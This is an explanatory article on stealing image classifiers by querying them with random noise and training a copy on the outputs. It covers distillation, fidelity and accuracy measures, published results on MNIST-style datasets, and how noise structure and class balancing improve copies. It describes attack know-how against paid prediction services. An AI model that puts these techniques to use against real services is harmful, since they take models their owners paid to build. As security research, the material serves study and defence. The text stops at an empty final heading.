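# Extracting neural networks with random noise queries

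## What is model extraction, and what counts as a noise query?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which an outsider sends inputs to a trained machine-learning model, records the outputs, and uses them to build a copy. The attacker sees neither the model's internals nor its training data. Any company that sells predictions through an online interface has to let customers send inputs and see outputs, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls *query access*. The obvious motive is commercial, since the owner paid for data, labelling and computing, and a thief hopes to pay only for queries. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) adds reconnaissance as a motive. Someone who holds a copy can study its internals to prepare other attacks on the original, for instance by searching for slightly altered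 images that the original will misclassify.

Most extraction attacks start with a collection of real images or texts. A few researchers have instead tried sending the model only random noise, similar to television static, and training a copy on its outputs. How much of the model's behaviour and internal computation an attacker can recover this way depends heavily on what counts as recovery.

The *victim* is the trained network under attack, and the *copy* is the network that the attacker trains to imitate it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "target model" and "substitute model" for the same pair, and an older literature on compressing networks uses "teacher" and "student".

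### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image, the input is a list of 784 numbers, and the output has one score for each class. The classifier computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which the owner keeps secret. The architecture is the number, size and type of the layers.

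The raw scores that come out of the last layer are the *logits*, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives a *softmax output* of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for rabbit. The *label* is the class with the highest probability, which is cat in this example.

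Each step loses information. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels, and the label would be the same whether the probability of cat was 0.665 or 0.999. Owners differ in which of these outputs they return, and that choice matters a good deal to an attacker.

### Training the copy

The attacker collects inputs, sends them to the victim, and stores each input with the victim's output in a *transfer set*. The attacker then trains a model on this set as on any labelled dataset, using the victim's outputs in place of human labels.

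Training one network to imitate another is older than its use in theft. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the technique *distillation* and used it to transfer what a large network or a group of networks had learned into a small one that took less computation to run. They thought that people had been held back by identifying a network's knowledge with its parameter values, and they instead treated it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different size can also learn. Extraction by imitation depends on the same idea, so a successful copy need not share any weights with the original.

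The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss. For one input, write $p$ for the victim's softmax output and $q$ for the copy's. The loss is

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

and training adjusts the copy's weights to lower its average over the transfer set. Suppose that the copy starts out giving one third to each animal. With the victim's output from above, the loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. A copy that matched the victim exactly would score 0.83, and nothing scores lower. The loss does not reach zero because the victim's own output is spread over several classes.

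The slope of this loss with respect to the copy's $k$-th logit is $q_k - p_k$. Here the slopes are −0.33 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.24 for rabbit, so a training step raises the cat logit, lowers the dog logit slightly and lowers the rabbit logit more. If the attacker sees only the label, $p$ becomes (1, 0, 0) and the slopes become −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. The dog and rabbit logits then fall by the same amount, so the copy can't learn from this label that the image was more like a dog than a rabbit.

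Hinton and colleagues wanted more of those hints. A victim trained on handwritten digits might give a particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. These probabilities contain information about the shape of the digit but barely affect the loss, so the team divided the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the probabilities in the animal example soften to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. An attacker who never sees the logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1, as Jagielski and colleagues did.

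In one experiment, Hinton's group removed every 3 from the transfer set of handwritten digits and trained a small network on the rest. It made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, mostly because its bias for the class "3" was much too low. Raising that one number brought its accuracy on threes to 98.6%, though it had never seen a 3 in training. With a transfer set of only 7s and 8s, the error rate over all ten digits was 47.3%, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction. The researchers chose the corrections by looking at test performance, which an attacker without real data could not do, and the remaining inputs were still real handwriting. Even so, a copy can evidently learn much of a task from a transfer set that doesn't cover all of it. Noise is the extreme case, because the transfer set contains no digits at all.

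### Accuracy, agreement, identical function, weights

Most later work follows Jagielski and colleagues in distinguishing four goals of model extraction, which differ greatly in difficulty.

*Accuracy* is how often the copy is right on real test data. *Agreement*, which most papers call fidelity, is how often it gives the same label as the victim, right or wrong. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give the standard formulas. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, victim $f$ and copy $\hat f$,

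$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An *identical function* is a stronger demand: the copy must match the victim on every possible input, including inputs that no user would ever send. *Weight recovery* means finding the victim's parameters themselves.

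A toy case shows how far apart these can lie. Let an image have two pixels, left and right, each between 0 and 1. The victim computes left − right and outputs class A if the result is positive, otherwise B. The copy computes 2 × left − 1 and applies the same rule. The victim's weights are therefore 1 and −1 with a bias of 0, while the copy's are 2 and 0 with a bias of −1, so the right pixel has no effect on the copy at all. Here are five test images:

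| Left, right | True class | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | A | A | A |
| 0.80, 0.20 | A | A | A |
| 0.20, 0.90 | B | B | B |
| 0.10, 0.70 | B | B | B |
| 0.45, 0.40 | B | A | B |

The copy's accuracy is 100%, compared with the victim's 80%, but its agreement is only 80% because it doesn't reproduce the victim's mistake. The two goals conflict in this way whenever the victim is imperfect, and a thief who only wants a working classifier will prefer accuracy. Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so an agreement figure means little without knowing what they were. If we instead draw both pixels uniformly at random, the two networks disagree on a quarter of the images, and agreement falls to 75%.

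The same thing happens with real networks. Jagielski's group trained copies on one transfer set of clothing images (the Fashion-MNIST dataset), changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Pairs of the resulting networks agreed on 93.4% of test images but only 60.2% of images made of uniform noise. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7% and 65.7%, because small irregularities in the graphics processors were enough to make training runs diverge. They concluded that an attacker who learns by imitation cannot expect agreement much above 93% on this task, even with the victim's exact training data. This is one small dataset, and the ceiling presumably varies by task. But I expect low agreement on noise to be common, because training on images such as clothes leaves a network's behaviour on noise largely unconstrained.

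*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) uses noise only to measure how well a copy matches its victim. The copies were trained on altered photographs and drawings. The paper reports how often copy and victim agree on test images and, separately, their "random agreement" on 4,000 images of uniform noise. Some of the victims were spiking networks, which encode the input with random pulses and can return different labels for the same image. On noise, copies agreed with these victims 38% less often than with ordinary ones, but the gap shrank to 8% after a correction for the victims' inconsistency with themselves.

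Two copies that each agree with the victim on 95% of inputs may also differ from each other on as many as 10%, if their errors fall on different inputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) looked for such differences in copies of a network that predicts income from census records. They made thousands of variants of each copy by switching off a few of its neurons at random. Even among variants with high agreement, they could find one that contradicted the original copy for 8 to 10% of people.

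An identical function would remove all such doubts, but extracting one can take an infeasible number of queries in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks, $3k$ neurons wide, whose output is non-zero on only about one in $p^k$ inputs, where $p$ is the number of values a pixel can take. An attacker may need on the order of $p^k$ queries to find one of those inputs. For 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is $256^{10}$, or roughly $10^{24}$, queries. Networks trained for practical use need not be this hard to extract, and attacks on them can succeed by exploiting their structure.

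Inputs and outputs can never determine a network's weights completely. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network still computes the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function either. An attacker can at best recover the victim's parameters up to changes of this kind. Two networks with different weights may therefore compute the same function, though those in the two-pixel example compute different ones.

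Researchers in this area do not always distinguish carefully between recovering a model's weights and copying its behavior. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) ran the first noise experiment on small image classifiers. They measured success by the copy's accuracy and did not compare its weights with the victim's.

### Noise, and photographs that people call random

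A *noise query* is an input drawn from a fixed random distribution, without using real data or earlier answers. The simplest kind sets each pixel independently to black or white with equal probability. Roberts and colleagues also used a model from physics in which neighbouring pixels influence each other, which produces blotches. These images still count as noise queries because the attacker fixes the distribution in advance and uses no photographs.

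Queries that depend on what the victim returned earlier are not noise queries under this definition, even if they look like static to a person. Some attackers make such queries by starting with a few natural images and nudging each one in the direction that most changes the copy's output. Others train a second network to generate inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree.

The word "random" is more confusing, because several papers use it for randomly chosen photographs, whose pixels are not random. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) copied networks with what their subtitle calls "random non-labeled data", which consisted of more than three million photographs from the public image collections ImageNet and COCO. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried victim networks with "random images", meaning photographs picked at random from a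 collection unrelated to the victim's task. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) later described the Knockoff Nets attack as using "random and publicly available data". Photographs contain edges, surfaces and shadows even when they are unrelated to the victim's task, so a reader who treats these results as evidence about noise queries will greatly overestimate how well noise works.

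"Data-free" is a safer term, but it covers more than noise. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. They put Roberts's noise attack in their data-free group and Knockoff Nets among the attacks that use real images from outside the victim's subject. Their data-free group also includes attacks where a generator produces the queries, even if that generator was trained on real photographs.

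Attackers use noise because it is easy to generate and requires no knowledge of the training data. A few lines of code produce a million images, so there is nothing to collect. Roberts's attacker knew the victim's architecture and input size and could read its softmax outputs, but did not need to know whether it classified digits, letters or shoes.

Queries may not be free, however. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) calculate the costs for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs that would cost about 2,400 dollars to label. A data-free attack with a trained generator takes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than 0.012 cents. An attacker with 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to 80 cents per query before reaching the same total. The calculation concerns generated queries, but an attacker using noise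 also saves on collecting data and can lose that saving if the attack takes too many queries.

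## How well did noise copy small image classifiers?

Roberts and colleagues presented their noise attack at a 2019 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their attacker knew the architecture, saw the softmax outputs, and could send as many queries as the attack required.

The victims were small convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image to detect local patterns such as edges. Each network sorted 28-by-28 greyscale images into ten classes. The images came from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), Fashion MNIST (clothes and shoes) and notMNIST (the letters A to J in many typefaces). Random guessing is about 10% accurate on each dataset.

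### From 600,000 images of static to a copy

The main experiment used *Bernoulli noise*, in which each pixel is independently black or white. Roberts and colleagues used ten probabilities of a pixel being white, ranging from 0.01 to 0.91, so some images had around 8 white pixels out of 784 and others had more than 700. If the probability had always been one half, nearly all the images would have been about equally bright. The researchers generated 600,000 images, ten times the size of the MNIST training set, and recorded the victim's softmax output for each one.

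The victims sorted this noise very unevenly. An even split would put 60,000 images in each class, but the MNIST victim put only 198 in its rarest. A copy trained on such a set could ignore the rare digit at almost no cost to its loss. To counter this, the researchers reweighted the classes, so that a mistake on an image from a rare class counted for more. The usual formula for such a weight is

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

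where $N$ is the number of images, $K$ the number of classes, and $n_c$ the number of images that the victim put in class $c$. For the rarest MNIST class this gives 600,000 / (10 × 198), or about 303. The rarest Fashion MNIST class had just 12 images, so each would get a weight of 5,000, and a dozen patches of static would carry a tenth of the total weight in training.

The team then trained a new network with the victim's architecture for 50 epochs, or passes through the transfer set. They left out dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to keep a network from memorising its examples. The researchers used real images only at the end, to measure the copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set. An attacker with no data could not run this test, so they would not know whether the theft had worked.

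| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy ÷ victim | Images in rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03% | 95.93% | 0.9687 | 198 |
| KMNIST | 94.79% | 81.18% | 0.8564 | 272 |
| Fashion MNIST | 92.16% | 75.31% | 0.8171 | 12 |
| notMNIST | 88.62% | 10.47% | 0.1181 | 3,950 |

The MNIST copy classified about 96% of digits correctly, even though its training included no images of digits or even pen strokes. But it made four times as many errors as the victim, and few people would pay for a digit reader with a 4% error rate. The KMNIST and Fashion MNIST copies were much less accurate but had clearly learned a good part of the task.

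On notMNIST the copy did no better than guessing, and the class counts don't explain why. The notMNIST victim assigned more noise examples to its rarest class than the other victims did to theirs, and the Fashion MNIST copy reached 75% with only 12 examples of one class. Failing to learn one class would also lower a copy's accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

These accuracies limit how often the copy and its victim can agree, but they can't show whether the copy has the victim's weights, despite the word "extracting" in the paper's title. On MNIST, the victim is wrong on 0.97% of test images and the copy on 4.07%, so both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 94.96%. They can agree on at most 96.90%, which would require the copy to repeat all the victim's mistakes. The MNIST copy must therefore have behaved much like its victim on real digits. The same arithmetic gives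 a much wider range for Fashion MNIST, from 67.47% to 83.15%, so that copy may have disagreed with its victim on anywhere from a sixth to a third of the images.

### Other distributions, and the Ising model

Roberts and colleagues also compared several kinds of noise in a smaller test on MNIST. Uniform noise, which makes every shade of grey equally likely, produced a copy with 11.72% accuracy. Normal noise, with pixel values from a bell curve, gave 68.79%, and noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, gave 70.03%. Bernoulli noise gave 76.58%, far below the 95.93% in the main experiment, so these figures are useful mainly for comparison with one another. The blotchy noise did best by a wide margin, at 98.02%, only one point below the victim.

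This noise comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each pixel $\sigma_i$ is either +1 (white) or −1 (black), and the probability of a whole image is

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i \sim j} \sigma_i \sigma_j\Big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A pair contributes +1 if its pixels match and −1 if they differ, so images with many matching neighbours are more likely. The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, and it sets how strongly neighbours pull each other into line.

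When a pixel's four neighbours are all white, the formula makes that pixel white with probability $1/(1+e^{-8\beta})$. This probability is 50% at $\beta = 0$, where the image is plain Bernoulli static. It rises to 92% at $\beta = 0.3$ and 99.8% at $\beta = 0.8$.

The pull on each pixel also affects the image as a whole. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) explains, in a different context, that a large grid changes abruptly from disorder to order at a critical temperature, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.44. At lower $\beta$ the image is a patchwork of small blotches, and at higher $\beta$ one colour tends to take over. At $\beta = 0.8$, a fully settled grid is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, though a simulation that stops early still has large patches of both.

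The best setting for copying was 0.3 or 0.8, depending on the dataset. These values lie on opposite sides of the transition, so no single degree of blotchiness worked best for every victim. An attacker would also have trouble choosing between them, because comparing their accuracy requires real test images. The 98.02% is therefore closer to what Ising noise can achieve with a well-chosen setting than to what an attacker could count on. Explaining why blotches help requires looking at what the victim's filters respond to.

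### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers had trained networks on noise, but to compress models rather than steal them. In *Distilling Model Knowledge*, Papamakarios (2015) compressed 30 MNIST networks into a single network with a tenth as many hidden neurons as each of them. Papamakarios included normally distributed noise mainly to show how much the choice of inputs matters, and warned that generating inputs at random is rarely a good idea. The network trained on noise still reached 91.98% accuracy. A run about a tenth as long reached 85.04%, and accuracy still seemed to be rising when the longer run ended.

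*Knowledge distillation using unlabeled mismatched images* (Kulkarni, Patil and Karande, 2017) came closer to the later attack, using a convolutional victim and a copy with the same architecture. The copy reached 84.5% with uniform noise.

After 2019, noise mostly appears as a weak baseline for cleverer methods. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019) reports an accuracy of 88.01% for random noise on MNIST with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and 87.58% with a different network. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Soft Targeted Transfer Set Synthesis* (2021) also reports 87.58%, but for LeNet-5. Two independent experiments are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so both papers are probably reporting the same measurement.

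In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) trained a half-size copy of LeNet-5 on uniform noise, using about as many images as the victim's training set contained. They then repeated the experiment with a balanced transfer set. They queried the victim for a label for each noise image and discarded the image if its class was already full. Balancing raised the copy's accuracy on MNIST from 81.62% to 92.88%, but it requires extra queries because the attacker discards many of the labeled images.

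These are the MNIST results side by side, with the victim's accuracy from the main experiment standing in for the smaller test of Roberts's team:

| Experiment | Noise | Victim | Copy | Copy ÷ victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, smaller test | Ising | 99.03% | 98.02% | 0.99 |
| Roberts and colleagues, main experiment | Bernoulli | 99.03% | 95.93% | 0.97 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Uniform, balanced classes | 99.34% | 92.88% | 0.93 |
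| Papamakarios | Normal | 98.67% | 91.98% | 0.93 |
| *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* | Random noise | 98.91% | 88.01% | 0.89 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Uniform | 99.1% | 84.5% | 0.85 |
| Nayak and colleagues | Uniform | 99.34% | 81.62% | 0.82 |
| Roberts and colleagues, smaller test | Uniform | 99.03% | 11.72% | 0.12 |

The central finding is well supported. Several groups, using different networks and different noise, made copies that correctly classified more than 80% of digits, without training them on any digit images.

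With uniform noise, Roberts's copy scored 11.72%, barely better than guessing, while two other groups passed 80% with the same family of noise and similarly small convolutional networks. The set-ups differed in details such as the range of pixel values, which was −0.3 to 0.7 for Kulkarni and 0 to 1 for Nayak. Differences in training may matter as much. Roberts's low score seems to reflect one particular set-up rather than uniform noise in general.

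Some attempts failed almost completely. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to victims with 12 convolutional layers and batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers. They used only the victim's labels, not its softmax output. Agreement between copy and victim was about 20% on MNIST and 17.55% on Fashion MNIST. A copy's agreement can't differ from its accuracy by more than the victim's error rate, so if these victims were reasonably accurate, the copies were nearly useless. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (2021) also found that noise gave very poor copies when the victim returned only labels. Pal's experiment differed from Roberts's in network depth, access to the victim's output and kind of noise, so we can't tell from it which of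 these caused the failure.

### What does the hardness ratio measure?

Roberts and colleagues proposed, based on four datasets, that how easily noise can copy a victim reflects the complexity of the dataset it was trained on. They suggested measuring "extraction hardness" as the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, though, confusingly, a higher number means that the victim is easier to copy. On this measure, MNIST is the simplest of the four and notMNIST is by far the most complex.

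Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) use the same ratio in *MAZE* to score attacks, and call it normalised clone accuracy. They train a generator to produce the queries and compare its ratio with that of uniform noise on the same victims. For a fixed victim, they treat a low ratio as a sign of a bad attack, whereas Roberts's team would infer that the dataset is complex.

The ratio can vary widely with the noise even when the dataset stays the same. In the smaller test by Roberts's team, the ratio for MNIST ranged from 0.12 with uniform noise to 0.99 with Ising noise. Switching from Ising to uniform noise was enough to move MNIST from the easy end of the scale to the hard end, where its ratio matched the team's notMNIST result to two decimal places.

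The ratio for Fashion MNIST varies nearly as much. It was 0.82 in the main experiment of Roberts's team but 0.41 in Kariyappa and colleagues' test, where uniform noise gave a copy with 37.59% accuracy. Nayak and colleagues got 0.37 with uniform noise and raised it to 0.77 by selecting noise images that balanced the classes, while keeping the dataset, the victim and the copy's architecture the same.

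The gap between noise and photographs as training material also depends on the classifier's architecture, so it doesn't measure the dataset alone. With convolutional networks on MNIST, noise reached 84.5%, against 98.1% for photographs. When Kulkarni and colleagues used fully connected networks instead, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer before it, noise came close to matching photographs.

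Architecture may also explain a strange result from Kariyappa and colleagues. Uniform noise gave a ratio of 0.82 on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, which is twice the ratio on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes. But the SVHN victim was a 20-layer network and the Fashion MNIST victim was a LeNet, so the architecture differed as well as the dataset.

The way the score is calculated also causes problems. A copy that only guesses still scores 0.11 against the notMNIST victim, and it would score at least 0.5 against any victim that chooses between two equally common classes. The ranking of the datasets also depends on counting correct answers instead of errors. Measured by errors, MNIST was harder to copy than KMNIST or Fashion MNIST. The MNIST copy made 4.2 times as many errors as its victim, compared with 3.6 times for KMNIST and 3.1 times for Fashion MNIST.

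A dataset's complexity can be measured without extracting a model. *Spectral Metric for Dataset Complexity Assessment* (2019) computes a score from the images and their labels, based on how hard the classes are to separate. The paper tested the score on MNIST by swapping images between two classes, then three, and so on up to ten, which makes the task harder by known steps. The score tracked the difficulty closely. The hardness ratio could be tested in a similar way, by training victims on increasingly scrambled versions of MNIST, keeping the noise and the architecture fixed, and checking whether the ratio falls as the scrambling increases.

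The ratio probably contains some information about the dataset. Roberts's team used the same kind of noise and the same procedure on all four datasets, so the differences between their results must come from the datasets and the victims trained on them. MNIST was also easier to copy than Fashion MNIST in the experiments of Nayak and of Pal, though only slightly in Pal's. But the gap between the two datasets varied. It was 0.15 for Roberts's team, and for Nayak's it was 0.45 with plain noise and 0.16 with balanced noise. The ratio is best read as a score for one attack on one victim, which is how Kariyappa's group used it.

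The notMNIST result is the most extreme of the four and most needs repeating. Nayak, Kariyappa and Pal all left the dataset out of their experiments. The victim classified nearly 89% of the letters correctly, so a network this small can learn the task. Without a repeat, it is hard to tell whether something about typeset letters makes Bernoulli noise ineffective or whether one training run failed.

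### A curiosity more than a threat

Roberts and colleagues wanted to show how much an attacker can do by knowing a network's architecture, and to draw attention to the odd fact that a convolutional network can learn so much from random noise. They did not present their attack as a realistic threat, and the phrase "petulant attacker" in their subtitle suggests as much.

Few researchers have since tried to turn plain noise into a serious attack. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tabulates 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and lists only Roberts's as using noise queries. In every other attack in the table that relies only on artificial images, the attacker trains a generator to make them. Noise typically appears in this literature as a baseline for new methods to beat, as in Kariyappa's paper, which describes its uniform-noise baseline as "similar, in spirit"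 to Roberts's proposal.

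## Which kinds of noise work, and why?

In the smaller MNIST test by Roberts and colleagues, the copy's accuracy ranged from 12% to 98% depending only on the kind of noise. Variety, meaning how different the images are to the victim model, probably explains part of the difference. Class balance, meaning how evenly the victim spreads the images over its classes, also matters, and an attacker can measure it directly from its outputs.

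### Why static all looks alike

If each pixel of a 784-pixel image is independently white with probability 0.5, the number of white pixels has a mean of 784 × 0.5 = 392 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 14$. About 95% of such images therefore have between 364 and 420 white pixels. They hardly differ in overall brightness, even though no two are likely to be identical.

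The same is true of local patterns. There are 512 possible black-and-white patterns for a 3-by-3-pixel filter, and they are all equally likely when each pixel has a 0.5 probability of being white. The filter has 676 positions in the image, so every image contains roughly the same mix of patterns, and the filter's average response barely changes from one image to the next. A network that averages its features over the whole image before classifying it will therefore compute nearly the same averages every time.

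Roberts's victim model had some protection against this. It pooled its features only over 2-by-2 blocks and then passed them to a layer with separate weights for each position, so it could distinguish two images by where their white pixels clustered. That may be why half-and-half static still produced a copy with 76.58% accuracy.

Changing the probability of a white pixel is an easy way to add variety. The sweep in Roberts's main experiment moves the mean number of white pixels from about 8 to about 713. It also changes the mix of local patterns. A 3-by-3 patch is entirely black 91% of the time at the lowest probability and 0.2% of the time at a probability of 0.5. The copy trained on this sweep reached 95.93%, but it also had ten times as many images and five times as many epochs as the copy trained on half-and-half static, so it's unclear how much of the 19-point gain came from the sweep.

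Generating more images from the same distribution doesn't solve the problem. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, trained copies of four vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Accuracy on ImageNet was 21.1% with 1,000 images of Gaussian noise and only 22.6% with a million. They explain that the network can barely distinguish the patches of a noise image, so it has little to compare. The copies learned from the victims' internal features, and the team measured accuracy by fitting a simple classifier on top, so this was not a black-box attack.

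### What blotches add

Independent pixels rarely line up into edges. An edge $n$ pixels tall, with a white column on one side and a black column on the other, requires $2n$ pixels to have particular colours. If each pixel is white with probability 0.5, the chance of this at a given place is $2^{-2n}$, which is 1 in 64 for an edge 3 pixels tall, 1 in 1,024 for 5 pixels, and about one in a million for 10. Digits consist largely of strokes with long edges, so an attacker learns little from static about how the victim responds to them.

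Random noise may still reveal a lot about a shallow victim. In two convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters, like those in Roberts's victim, each output depends on a window of 5 by 5 pixels, which has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible black-and-white patterns. A 28-by-28 image contains 576 of these windows, so 60,000 images contain about 35 million, or about one per possible pattern on average. Some patterns repeat, so by this count half-and-half static covers nearly two thirds of them. The later layers' possible inputs get no such coverage, because those layers combine features from across the image.

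Correlation between neighbouring pixels makes long edges common and also increases variety. Suppose an image has 49 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, each entirely black or entirely white. The mean number of white pixels is still 392, but the standard deviation rises from 14 to 56. The blotches of the Ising model are less regular but have the same effect.

Roberts's team suggested that Ising noise did so well because its pixels are correlated. They also found that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased $\beta$, the strength of the pull between neighbours, and guessed that the best value reflects how correlated the pixels in the victim's dataset are. That would fit their results, in which the best value was 0.8 for notMNIST, whose letters often have thick, solid strokes, and 0.3 for the other three datasets. But this is still a conjecture, because they tested only four datasets and didn't measure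 the correlation in any of them. Raising $\beta$ also changes both the edges in the noise and its variety, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

*Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that structure matters. It makes "hierarchical noise" by drawing uniform noise on grids of 1 by 1, 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on up to 32 by 32 cells, enlarging all the grids to the same size, and adding them together with random weights. The coarse grids add large areas of colour, and the finest adds ordinary static. The method uses neither real images nor the victim's answers to make the noise, so these are still noise queries.

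The victim was an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 that returned only labels. Querying it with uniform noise produced a copy with only 13.99% accuracy, and switching to hierarchical noise added 59 points. On MNIST, where uniform noise reached 96%, the switch added less than 2 points. The structure of the noise therefore mattered more on the harder task.

Vo and colleagues also found that the CIFAR-10 victim's internal features for static formed one tight cluster, far from its features for photographs. Static scored zero on a measure of how much of the real images' range an artificial set spans. Images made from hierarchical noise with further warping and mixing scored 67%, though only 7% on a stricter measure, the share of real images that have an artificial one close by. These images were evidently still far from photographs, but they exercised much more of the network.

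### Which classes does static fall into?

A victim model has to assign every image to some class, and it tends to assign most noise images to a few classes. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) sent a million noise images to a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, which classified most of them as 8. They suggested that this happens because an 8 shares a lot of structure with the other digits.

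They then averaged all the noise images that the network had assigned to each digit. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. Comparing real digits with these averages classified 25.8% of them correctly, well above chance. Static therefore carries some information about what each class looks like, though the amount in any one image is tiny.

Nayak and colleagues found the same skew toward 8. Their MNIST victim assigned 29,280 of 60,000 uniform noise images to that class and only 233 to class 1. Their Fashion MNIST victim assigned none to sneakers or ankle boots. Sneakers were also the rarest class for Roberts's Fashion MNIST victim, and the resulting copy classified most sneakers and ankle boots as sandals. The CIFAR-10 victim had the most extreme skew, with 49,971 of 50,000 images in a single class and none in six others.

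One way to summarise such counts is the relative entropy used by Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*. If the victim puts a share $p_k$ of the images in class $k$, and there are $K$ classes, the score is

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

This measure is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0 when all images fall into the same class. Nayak's counts give 0.70 for MNIST, 0.50 for Fashion MNIST and 0.002 for CIFAR-10. The copies' accuracies fall in the same order, from 81.62% to 33.49% to 14.38%, but the tasks also get harder in that order.

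A cleaner test keeps the task and image quality fixed. Nayak's team took about 10,000 real CIFAR-10 training images and varied how many classes they came from. With images from only two classes, the copy's accuracy across all ten was 19.56%, about what it would get by recognising those two perfectly and nothing else. Accuracy rose steadily to 71.24% with all ten classes. Missing classes can evidently lower the copy's accuracy a great deal, even when every image is a real photograph from the victim's training set.

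### Balancing the noise

Nayak's team balanced their noise images across classes by drawing images until each class had enough and discarding any extras. For a set of 60,000 images with ten classes, the quota was 6,000 per class.

The researchers also tried augmentation, altering the images during training by rotating, flipping and rescaling them and adding more noise. The table gives the copy's accuracy in each case.

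| Victim's dataset | Victim | Plain noise | Balanced | Plain, augmented | Balanced, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.34% | 81.62% | 92.88% | 89.01% | 95.76% |
| Fashion MNIST | 90.84% | 33.49% | 70.15% | 38.37% | 74.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.03% | 14.38% | 31.30% | 47.50% | 67.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.05% | 2.09% | 5.40% | 3.30% | 18.20% |

Balancing the classes helped in every row of the table. The largest gain was on Fashion MNIST, where the unbalanced set had no examples of two classes. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the team used normally distributed noise because it filled the class quotas faster, but the result was still poor.

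On CIFAR-10, augmentation helped about twice as much as balancing did. Nayak's team say it helped mainly by strengthening the classes that had few images. Rescaling and rotating static may also have helped by blending neighbouring pixels, which would introduce some of the correlation that plain noise lacks. The team did not test the alterations separately, so the table is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

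Frank and Davis later came within a few points of these results with larger victim networks. They selected normally distributed noise by predicted class, augmented it heavily, and also blended pairs of images. Their copies reached 69.24% on CIFAR-10 and 22.09% on CIFAR-100. Since two groups got similar results with different networks, selection and augmentation can probably make noise work this well.

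### The price of a rare class

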